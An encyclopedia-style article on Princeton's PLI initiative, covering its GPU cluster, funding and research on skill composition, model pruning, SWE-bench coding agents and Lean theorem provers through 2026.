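# Princeton Language and Intelligence and the Princeton AI Lab

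## How PLI began and got its GPUs, 2022 to March 2024

Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI) is a Princeton University research initiative on large language models. It started in September 2023 under Sanjeev Arora, who specialises in theoretical computer science and machine learning. PLI brings together faculty from computer science and many other departments, and employs its own research fellows and engineers. It uses a cluster of 300 GPUs, which Princeton bought mainly with endowment money. According to Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026), PLI keeps its name within a larger academic unit, Data and Intelligent Systems.

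A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. The network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, typically billions of them, called parameters or weights. Training means feeding the network a very large body of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and gradually adjusting the parameters so that it predicts the next token more accurately. A network that does this well enough can also answer questions and write computer code. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which takes far less computation. Training and fine-tuning both run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or fine-tune it, even if the developer keeps the training data private. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4,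 outsiders can only send in text and read the output.

### From the trustees to the launch

Arora and Jennifer Rexford, Princeton's provost, told the student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian (2023), that setting up PLI took about a year. That puts the first discussions in autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot's sudden popularity sped up the process. In March 2023 Arora presented to the university's Board of Trustees. Rexford became provost that same month, after chairing the computer science department. She said the presentations at that meeting floated the idea that AI was moving so quickly that Princeton should handle it differently and work out where it stood relative to industry. Arora and Meredith Martin, who directs Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, both suggested that Rexford had probably been pivotal in winning the board's approval.

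The launch took place on the afternoon of 26 September 2023. The programme in Princeton University's *AI@Princeton* (2023) listed short talks by more than a dozen faculty members on how large models work, their effects on society and their uses in research. In his talk, Arora announced that PLI would soon have access to a $10 million computing budget.

PLI stated three aims on its website: to develop a fundamental understanding of large AI models, to make them usable for research and teaching across the disciplines, and to study their social and ethical implications while developing methods "to avert any harms". *Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative pushes the boundaries of large AI models* (Fuller-Wright, 2023) described funding for postdoctoral fellows, research scientists and engineers, as well as a computer cluster that would be among the biggest in academia. The faculty already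 included Danqi Chen, a co-developer of the language model RoBERTa, who became PLI's associate director, and Karthik Narasimhan, whom the university credits as a co-inventor of GPT.

To illustrate the second aim, Arora gave The Daily Princetonian the example of a scholar who has a fair amount of text to sort into categories, a job that needs more intelligence than a text search can supply. He said that using ChatGPT would probably cost more than using a local cluster, and that it might cause legal problems if the texts were proprietary, though he added that the legal point needed looking into. PLI might also build its own models for particular fields.

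Early in 2024 PLI awarded its first seed grants, to 14 projects across the campus. *CDH Postdocs Among PLI Seed Grant Awardees* (2024), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, describes three of them. Happy Buzaaba and the linguist Christiane Fellbaum were assembling high-quality datasets in eleven African languages, including Igbo and Wolof, which language models handle badly because there is too little human-annotated text. Wouter Haverals and Martin planned to bring computer scientists and humanists together to work on the question of what literary style is. Christine Roughan and two historians set out to build tools for reading handwritten manuscripts by machine, and she was training models on medieval Arabic scientific texts. None of these three projects needs hundreds of GPUs, and the case for the big cluster rested mostly on the first aim, understanding the models themselves.

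### The cluster

Nvidia's H100 processors were in such demand that having the money was not enough to get them. In autumn 2023, Arora said that buyers had already taken all of the 2024 production. Princeton still had its H100s by March 2024, when the university's *AI at Princeton* (2024) described a cluster of 300.

The endowment paid for most of the purchase, which the university called a "multimillion-dollar investment". Neither the university nor the trade publication Data Center Dynamics gave an exact price. Arora's $10 million is not a reliable estimate of the price, because it was a budget for computing in general and may have covered more than these chips or only part of their cost.

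The racks at the High-Performance Computing Research Center on Princeton's Forrestal campus are reserved for "larger projects through" PLI, according to a photo caption in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Photo* (2024). Researchers reach PLI's share of the hardware through Della, a big cluster that the whole university uses. They first fill out a request form, according to Princeton Language and Intelligence's user guide, *The Della cluster and the PLI partition*. Once PLI approves the request, they submit jobs to one of several queues set aside for its projects. PLI's own fellows get access with the post, according to Princeton University's job notice *AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows*.

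Princeton had many other GPUs. Princeton University's *Computing facilities* (2024) lists 720 in a computer science department cluster, 256 in an engineering school cluster, and 668 in Della, a figure that may include the new H100s. But chips training a single model together must exchange updates constantly, and the machines in the two smaller clusters had network links of only 10 gigabits per second, which is slow for training on hundreds of chips. The new purchase gave Princeton 300 of the fastest chips then on general sale, networked together.

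The number does not appear to have changed since. The job notice, which asked for applications by the end of 2025, listed "300 H100s" for fellows, and the university used the same figure in July 2026 in *Princeton's Endowment Promotes Affordability and America's Competitive Edge* (2026). Princeton may have since added other hardware that it does not count as part of this cluster.

The closest comparison is Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together and opened in 2022 with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Priscilla Chan. In October 2023, three weeks after PLI's launch, the Kempner Institute (2023) announced that it had bought 384 H100s to add to its 144 A100s, the previous generation of chip. Princeton ordered fewer H100s. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) describes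 a later expansion to 1,144 GPUs, including 424 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Harvard's total of H100s and H200s rose from 384 to 808, while Princeton's, as far as published figures show, stayed at 300.

The difference in money is less certain. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) cites a Yale report in which an unnamed senior Harvard professor said $150 million of the gift was for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries. If that second-hand figure is right, Kempner can spend an average of $10 million a year on computing, which equals the entire budget Arora announced at the launch. Harvard was also considering spending about $25 million more on a second cluster of about the same size, open to the entire university, but had not settled the amount.

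### What 300 H100s can do

A rough calculation shows what a cluster of this size puts within reach. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Real training runs get only part of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Forty percent is a fair assumption; Meta reported about that much for its Llama 3 models. On those figures the cluster delivers:

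300 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²² operations a day

The cost of training follows from a rule of thumb that researchers at OpenAI popularised in 2020: six operations for every parameter and every token. Two of the six go into making the prediction, and four into working out how each parameter should change. Meta trained Llama 2, an open-weight family from 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. For the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, the sum is:

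6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

That is about eight days' work for all 300 chips. Kempner's published estimates give a similar figure. The institute estimated that the same job would take about six weeks on its 144 A100s, and that an H100 is nearly three times as fast as an A100. At those rates, 300 H100s would take about a week.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but a commonly cited estimate from the research group Epoch AI is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Princeton's cluster would need more than five years to do that many, even with no other users and no breakdowns. So when PLI started, its researchers could train small models from scratch, but nothing close to the scale of GPT-4, the leading commercial system at the time.

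Fine-tuning takes much less compute. Training the same 7-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens would take eight H100s less than four hours. A cluster of 300 can run dozens of such experiments at once, and Chen named fine-tuning existing models as one of its intended uses.

A university's rules for sharing GPUs matter almost as much as how many it has, because nobody gets the whole cluster for long. Elise Porter, Kempner's executive director, said that at most institutions a large project would mean stopping all other work for months. Kempner's standard rules limit each person to 16 GPUs at a time and each account, which several people may share, to 96. The eight-day training run would take nearly four weeks on 96 H100s and five months on 16.

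### Why a university should do this

Rexford told The Daily Princetonian that companies have little reason to invest heavily in some important questions, such as research in the humanities or how people should evaluate and govern language models. Her colleague Arvind Narayanan, who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, made a similar argument in 2024. He said that most of computer science helps industry make technology work better and cheaper, and that some part of the field should exist "to hold power to account".

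Arora said that universities, "as disinterested parties," can help society and government understand and manage AI, and that this requires the expertise to be out in the open. Princeton is not entirely disinterested. Elad Hazan, a Princeton professor who works on aligning AI with human values, also heads Google DeepMind's laboratory in Princeton, which the university names among its close partners. Still, because the endowment paid for its cluster, Princeton is less indebted to the industry than it would be if the cluster had been funded by a gift from Meta's chief executive.

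He also thought the available models left a gap. In March 2024 he described them as two extremes, either closed models "about which we do not know any details" or fully open ones "about which we know all the details, but frankly they aren't very good." He said Princeton would lead "in the open space" with open models that support academic research and earn the public's trust.

By the arithmetic above, Princeton could not train an open rival to GPT-4, but it could develop better small models. Rexford argued that if the technology is to spread without a few companies locking it up, how to make smaller models is a research subject in its own right. Princeton could also study how open-weight models trained by others work, or how to improve them. Arora's two extremes leave out models like Llama 2, which was already available with public weights but undisclosed training data. Working on such models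 was the most practical use of a cluster of 300 GPUs, but it left PLI relying on companies to keep publishing their weights.

Neither of them argued for public money as such. Princeton has described the cluster as keeping AI "in the public sphere", but it paid with its own funds. Rexford reasoned that a project at such an early stage has trouble winning government grants, so the university would pay to get "a flywheel going", and federal agencies and foundations could take over later. She did not expect projects like PLI to need central university support indefinitely and said "that would be a failure". She did not say when the outside money should arrive or how much of the cost it should cover.

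## First results on skills, smaller models and coding agents, 2023 to 2024

PLI's first papers already relied on outside money, which Rexford expected to take over later. Three came out in October 2023, within weeks of the launch and months before Princeton reported having its H100s. One tested how well models combine skills, another showed how to make small models out of a larger one, and the third turned real programming problems into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Their acknowledgements list the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, Oracle and Microsoft, but no Princeton cluster. Arora, Chen and Narasimhan were each last author on one of the papers, a position computer scientists usually give to the head of the group. All three professors were continuing work they had begun before PLI existed.

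### Arora and the combining of skills

Arora spent most of his career on the theory of computation. He shared the Gödel Prize in 2001 for work on the PCP theorem, which implies that for many problems even an approximate answer is hard to compute. He became interested in language models because he was puzzled that when companies trained larger models on more text, the models improved at many tasks at once, although their average error in predicting the next word hardly changed. Researchers call this appearance of new abilities emergence.

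Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offered a statistical explanation. The paper came out in July 2023, before PLI's launch, and a footnote records that Arora did the work at Google DeepMind, where Anirudh Goyal was a researcher. They started from a published scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs:

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

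Here L is the average prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is error that no model can avoid, because people can continue most sentences in several ways. The other two terms measure the model's own mistakes. Making both N and D ten times larger roughly halves those terms, so a large drop in mistakes can appear as only a small change in total error.

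Arora and Goyal illustrated such a mistake with an old test sentence, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that cannot tell which group "they" refers to makes an avoidable error, and correcting it requires grammar and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

Arora and Goyal then assumed that understanding any passage takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very long list. They defined a model's competence at a skill as the share of passages needing that skill on which it answers comprehension questions correctly. They used random graph theory to show that, whichever passages the model fails on, most skills cannot have much more than their proportional share of the failures.

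The argument extends from single skills to combinations. If the passages are joined in pairs, and a pair counts as failed when the model fails on either half, the failure rate at most doubles. A model scaled up tenfold makes about half as many mistakes, which offsets the doubling. The larger model should therefore handle pairs of skills about as well as the smaller one handled single skills, and another tenfold increase should take it to sets of four. In the paper's example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at them individually. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then handle most sets of eight. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets, so it cannot have seen more than a tiny fraction of them in training.

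That conclusion matters because researchers dispute whether language models only stitch together pieces of their training text. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued that they do, and called them "stochastic parrots". But the theory assumes, chiefly, that text mixes skills at random and that errors on comprehension questions track errors in prediction. It also predicts competence only on text similar to the training data. Experiments were needed to test whether real models combine skills.

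In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed a test of whether language models can combine skills. They chose 101 skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor, red herring and everyday physics, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. A program picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write a sensible text about the topic that shows all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. When asked to combine four skills in a text about duelling, GPT-4 wrote about a swordsman who compared the certainty of his victory to an object's fall and blamed any possible defeat on uneven ground. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question.

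With a round 100 skills, the number of ways to choose five is:

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

The full list of 101 gives about 79 million, and the topics multiply that by 100. Even this does not prove that an answer is new, because a training corpus can hold tens of billions of sentences. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often the skills and topics turn up in RedPajama, a public corpus. After they removed the 17 commonest skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of sentences and the average topic in at most 0.22%, out of at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently of one another, the share of five-skill combinations present anywhere in the corpus is at most:

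0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.07

GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations in the strictest version of the test. Even if it had copied every combination it could have seen, about two-fifths of its successes would have been new. With six skills, GPT-4 earned full marks on 8% of the combinations, while the corpus could contain only about 0.1% of them.

The six-skill result is much stronger than the five-skill result. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and a corpus twice as large as assumed would invalidate the argument for five skills. The argument for six would still hold if the corpus were fifty times larger than assumed. Both results assume independence, which the researchers had checked only for pairs of skills.

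They graded the texts with GPT-4 and, separately, with Llama 2 70B, and checked samples by hand. A text could earn one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within the length limit. The table shows how often a model got full marks from GPT-4 in at least one of three attempts. The strict version drops the common skills and gives no credit for a skill the text names.

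| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| Xwin-LM 70B | 42% | 22% | 9% | 8% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, strict version | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |

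Xwin-LM, an open-weight model built on Llama 2, had just overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular ranking of chatbots. But on this test it scored closer to GPT-3.5. Yu and colleagues suspected that developers were "cramming for the leaderboard" by training their models on material close to the popular tests.

GPT-4 was grading its own output, however, and the model graders favoured models from their own family. Llama 2 70B gave much higher marks to a smaller Llama 2 model than to a Mistral model, while GPT-4 gave the two similar marks. In a small trial, five human graders differed from one another about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average, so human grading was not obviously more reliable. The humans were stricter about whether a text made sense. The results also depend on the choice of skills. The researchers removed skills that were hard to combine or grade, and published only a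 tenth of the list to discourage developers from training models specifically for the test, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check the rest.

The test needed little hardware. The researchers queried the GPT models over the internet and ran the Llama 2 models on two A100s. OpenAI helped fund a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), so Arora's "disinterested parties" sometimes take money from the companies whose models they test. Researchers still cite the theory, including in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026).

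### Chen and smaller models

Danqi Chen worked on training efficiency well before PLI. She co-wrote *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) as part of a team of ten, most of them at Facebook AI. *RoBERTa* repeated the training of BERT, Google's influential 2018 language model, with varied settings and amounts of data. The team found that Google had trained BERT far too little, and that with a better training recipe it could match or beat every model released since.

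Small models take little compute to run, but training one from scratch can take a trillion tokens or more. Chen's group at Princeton worked on this practical problem, which suited a university. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 down to models with 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters.

Xia and colleagues first fixed the shape of the smaller model. Llama 2 is a stack of 32 layers. Each layer contains 32 attention heads, which pick out relevant earlier words, and passes a list of 4,096 numbers to the next layer. For the 2.7-billion version, they copied the dimensions of an existing model of that size, which meant keeping all 32 layers but reducing each to 20 heads and the lists to 2,560 numbers. Earlier pruning methods often left different numbers of heads in different layers, which slows a model down.

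The next step decides which parts to keep. Every layer, head and dimension gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. Training adjusts the masks along with the model's parameters, to keep prediction error low while a penalty pushes the masks towards the chosen shape. If the masks in a layer add up to h heads, the penalty is:

λ × (h − 20) + φ × (h − 20)²

The factors λ and φ also adjust during training, increasing the penalty while the model's shape differs from the target. The masks settle close to 0 or 1, and the researchers then delete the parts with the lowest mask values. This stage used 0.4 billion tokens.

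Cutting damages the model, so they trained what was left on another 50 billion tokens. It recovered well on code but badly on general web text. To correct this, they estimated the error a Llama 2 model of the smaller size would have reached on each kind of text. At regular intervals they multiplied each kind's share of the training data by e^Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the model's error still exceeded that estimate, and rescaled the shares to add up to one. The share of C4, a large collection of web pages, rose from 15% to 49%.

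On eleven standard tests, the 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for OpenLLaMA 3B v2, which was trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0%, compared with 50.0% for TinyLlama, a slightly smaller model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Xia and colleagues estimated that their method used about 3% of the computation needed to train a comparable model from scratch. At the speeds they reported, the second stage for the larger model took about a week on 16 GPUs. Microsoft supplied cloud credits for the research.

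The 3% excludes the computation Meta used to train the original 7-billion-parameter model, which by the rule of thumb for training computation was about 100 times what the 50 billion tokens required. The comparison is also with other developers' models, which were trained on different data, so part of the advantage may come from the quality of Meta's undisclosed training text. The pruned models also performed considerably worse than the original. Llama 2 7B averaged 64.6%, and it scored 46.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where both pruned models scored near the 25% expected from guessing.

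Even so, this is a good example of what a university can do with an open-weight model. Meta later used a similar method, pruning a larger model to make the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models it released in September 2024.

### Narasimhan and language agents

Karthik Narasimhan co-wrote OpenAI's first GPT paper with three others in 2018. It showed that a model trained to predict text could learn many language tasks with a little fine-tuning. He later turned to language agents, which are models that take an action, such as running a search or a program, and read the result before choosing the next action.

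Narasimhan also co-wrote *ReAct* (2022), which set out a simple and influential way to build such agents. Before each action, the model writes a "thought" in ordinary language. The thought becomes part of the text the model reads when choosing its next action, but changes nothing in the outside world. To answer a factual question, the model might write that it needs a person's birthplace, search for the person, read the result and decide what to look up next. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on 3D printing, still describes the same loop of thought, action and observation.

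Why ReAct works is less clear. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which the gains on planning tasks came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the problem at hand, not from alternating thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance. These results are a serious objection to the claim that writing down thoughts makes a model plan better, but a weaker objection to using the loop to connect a model to tools, as Narasimhan's group went on to do.

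### Turning GitHub issues into a test

By 2023 the usual programming tests required only a few lines of self-contained code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used tasks closer to a programmer's job, taken from GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code. Users report bugs there as "issues", and programmers submit fixes as "pull requests", often with tests to show that the fix works.

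The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the task if, after its changes, the tests for the fix pass and the tests of existing features still pass.

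The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changed 33 of them. No model of the time could read that much at once, so a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. A version of the open-weight model CodeLlama that the group fine-tuned on 10,000 other fixes solved 0.70%. Poor search explained part of the failure, but Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had edited. In one case, a model found the right function in the documentation tool Sphinx but wrote code that ignored a user setting, so the code failed a test with that setting switched off.

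All these models had a single attempt at writing the fix, without running any code. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) turned the model into an agent and examined what kind of interface it should have. Human programmers use an editor with menus and windows. Models struggled with the obvious alternative, the Linux shell, where one types commands. Small edits were awkward to express, and the shell gave no warning when an edit broke the code.

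The researchers wrote a handful of simple commands for the agent. It can search for files or text, and if a search finds more than 50 matches, it gets advice to narrow the search instead of a list of results. It sees 100 lines of a file at a time. When it edits a file, a checker looks for basic errors, rejects a broken edit and shows the agent what went wrong. Older output is shortened to a single line to leave room for the current step.

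With this interface GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full benchmark, up from 1.31% in a single attempt without it. On a subset of 300 easier tasks, the model solved 2.67% in a single attempt, 11% as an agent with only the shell and a worked example, and 18% with the new interface, so letting the model act accounted for slightly more of the gain than the interface did. Copying tools made for people could even lower the score. When Yang and colleagues gave the agent a search that stepped through results one by one, as a text editor does, it looked at every match until it ran out of budget and solved 12% of the tasks, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search.

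SWE-agent came out in May 2024, after the H100s had arrived, but its results did not depend on them. The researchers did not change the models' parameters, and they paid OpenAI and Anthropic for access. They capped spending at $4 a task, so one run through all 2,294 tasks would cost at most about $9,200. They also tried open-weight models, including Llama 3, and found them too weak. PLI's best-known early work was open-source software that ran on closed models, which differed from Arora's plan to lead with open ones.

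Researchers still build on the idea that agents need their own interfaces, and some now want to go further. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats designs like SWE-agent's as transitional and proposes rebuilding software so that machines can call it directly. Others have returned to graphical interfaces made for people. In 2024, Yang and colleagues thought models' vision was too poor for them to operate graphical programs, but in the benchmark *CUA-SWE* (2026), agents operate such programs while writing code.

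### From 2% to 81%, and out of favour

SWE-bench quickly became a standard test for AI companies. OpenAI used it to track how well its models could act on their own, which was one of the risks in its safety framework. But OpenAI found many tasks unfair, because the issue was too vague or the tests demanded one particular solution. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and published the 500 that passed (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). By February 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9%. That is not directly comparable with Claude 2's 1.96% on the full benchmark, but better task selection can explain only a small part of the rise.

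That same month OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. One task, from the code checker Pylint, could be passed only by a program with a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that their task descriptions did not mention.

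By that count, about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, which was only slightly above the leading models' scores. Some models had also passed faulty tests by remembering the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions.

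Jimenez and colleagues had checked for memorisation in 2023 and found that most models did about equally well on fixes from before and after the start of that year. They also pointed out that anyone could keep adding new issues to the benchmark. But the industry settled on a fixed set of 500 public tasks, which became less useful the longer they stayed online. OpenAI, which had selected those tasks, now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a different benchmark on which it found less memorisation.

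Newer tests keep their material private. Specific Labs, a company that builds such tests, gave agents ten tasks from businesses' private code (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, but ten tasks are too few for a precise ranking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

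## Theorem proving, safety and open models, 2025 to 2026

SWE-bench's tests sometimes rejected correct programs. Mathematics allows stricter marking because a computer can check an entire proof. Since early 2025, PLI's researchers have used such checks to train models on proofs the models wrote themselves.

### Formal proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

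`theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)`

The first pair of brackets introduces two natural numbers, a and b. The next two pairs contain the assumptions that a and b are even, and the claim comes after the last colon. To prove it, one writes a as m + m and b as n + n, then shows that a + b equals (m + n) + (m + n). Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the assumptions, the definitions or theorems it has already checked.

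A proof that passes Lean's check needs no human grader, and it is equally certain whether a weak model or a strong one wrote it. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If the translator leaves out a condition, Lean may certify a proof of a different theorem.

### Goedel-Prover

Few people write Lean, so there is little Lean code to train on. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) started from about 930,000 school and competition problems in ordinary language. They fine-tuned two models to translate the problems into Lean, which gave most problems two versions in different styles. Each translation had to compile, and another language model compared it with the original. Together with an existing collection, the translations made up 1.78 million formal statements, nearly all without proofs.

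The researchers then ran an open-weight prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, 16 times on every statement and checked the results with Lean. They kept one correct proof for each solved statement and fine-tuned DeepSeek's base model on these proofs. They ran the new prover on the same statements, and it solved some that the old one could not, which gave them more proofs for the next round of training. After eight rounds, they had proofs of more than 800,000 statements.

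This is a limited form of self-improvement, one of Arora's recent themes. The others are models' knowledge of their own abilities and extracting lists of skills from models, which continues the work behind Skill-Mix. Self-improvement is easier in Lean because the checker rejects incorrect proofs, so the model doesn't train on them.

All the experiments ran on PLI's servers. Generating the proofs for a full round took six hours on 64 H100s, and one pass of training took about 12 hours on four H100s. Eight rounds come to roughly 3,500 GPU-hours, or half a day on PLI's whole cluster. Checking the proofs took another ten hours a round on 8,000 ordinary processors.

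On miniF2F, a benchmark of 244 high-school and olympiad problems, the prover solved 57.6% given 32 attempts at each, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek's best version. It solved only seven of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a hard American competition for undergraduates. Lin and colleagues first counted eight, but the Lean version of one problem turned out to be wrong.

### Learning from the checker's messages

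Six months later, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) described two provers fine-tuned from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Unlike the first prover, which wrote each proof without feedback, the new ones receive Lean's error messages along with their failed attempt and can try to repair the proof twice. With 32 attempts at each problem, these repairs raised the larger model's PutnamBench total from 43 to 57. When the researchers withheld the error messages but still let the model revise its proofs, it did much worse.

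They also changed the training problems, because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. They turned unfinished steps of failed proofs into smaller problems, and had a language model write easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. If a statement might be false, they also added its negation. The final stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards proofs that pass the checker. For this stage, they used only problems that the model solved sometimes but no more than 75% of the time.

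Long training had a side effect. The model succeeded more often on its first attempt but less often over 32, because its attempts had become too similar. The researchers therefore averaged each trained model with the one it started from:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_start + α × θ_trained

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The averaged model produced more varied proofs and solved more problems when given many attempts.

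| Prover | Parameters | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | 7 billion | 57.6% | 7 (512 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 47 (1,024 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, small | 8 billion | 84.6% | not listed |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, large, with repairs | 32 billion | 90.4% | 86 (184 attempts) |

The 8-billion-parameter model solves about five more miniF2F problems than DeepSeek's. It has about one-eightieth as many parameters, but that ratio exaggerates the difference in computation, because DeepSeek's model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. The smaller model does need much less memory. It fits easily on one H100, while DeepSeek's takes a server full of them.

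Lin and colleagues concluded that researchers can advance formal proving "without access to extremely large models". Their prover runs without one, but DeepSeek's large model generated much of the early training data, and producing its corrected proofs took 144 H100s. The project had co-authors at Nvidia and Amazon and received part of its funding from a seed fund of the Princeton AI Lab, which by then housed PLI.

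### Goedel-Architect

PLI's strongest result of 2026 was *Goedel-Architect*, for which Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) built software around DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose open-weight model, without training any model. All but one of the 17 people who wrote the paper, including Arora and Chen, list PLI as their affiliation.

The model first writes a blueprint, a Lean file that breaks the theorem into smaller results, or lemmas, and records how they depend on each other. Several copies of a prover then work on the lemmas in parallel. Each receives only its own lemma and the results its proof may use, and can search Mathlib, Lean's shared library of theorems. If a prover fails, it reports that the lemma is too hard or looks false, sometimes with a checked counterexample. The model then revises the blueprint, keeping the lemmas already proved, and the provers try again.

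On an enlarged PutnamBench of 672 problems, the first blueprints led to 200 proofs, and up to 16 revisions raised the total to 508, or 75.6%. The run cost $294 in fees. Hilbert, a comparable open system, solved 70.0%. Chung and colleagues estimated that a single run of Hilbert would cost about $163,000, because it relies on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the difference in cost comes from DeepSeek's low prices, but Hilbert also tends to keep splitting up a plan that cannot work, which the blueprint is designed to avoid.

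The system solved 597 problems, or 88.8%, when given proofs in ordinary language as a guide and up to four attempts. Some closed systems had already passed 99%. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the models' training data ended, Goedel-Architect solved three of six problems. For all three, the researchers first had Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro write a proof in ordinary language, so the result does not show what open models can do alone.

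### What a small prover is still for

General models can now do far harder mathematics. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Claude had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. A few weeks later, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) described ten results from OpenAI, including one Gowers had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

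According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities certified it the next day after several independent checks. No group of human referees could have read that much in a day.

Proofs in ordinary language are slower to check and easier to get wrong. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems and had 30 mathematicians referee the answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent theorem in its attempted proof of one result. Momus, a Princeton team's system that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove the opposite of the right answer to the first problem. Referees rejected its first six solutions, but it solved the seventh problem. Lean would have caught these errors if someone had first stated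 the problems in it correctly.

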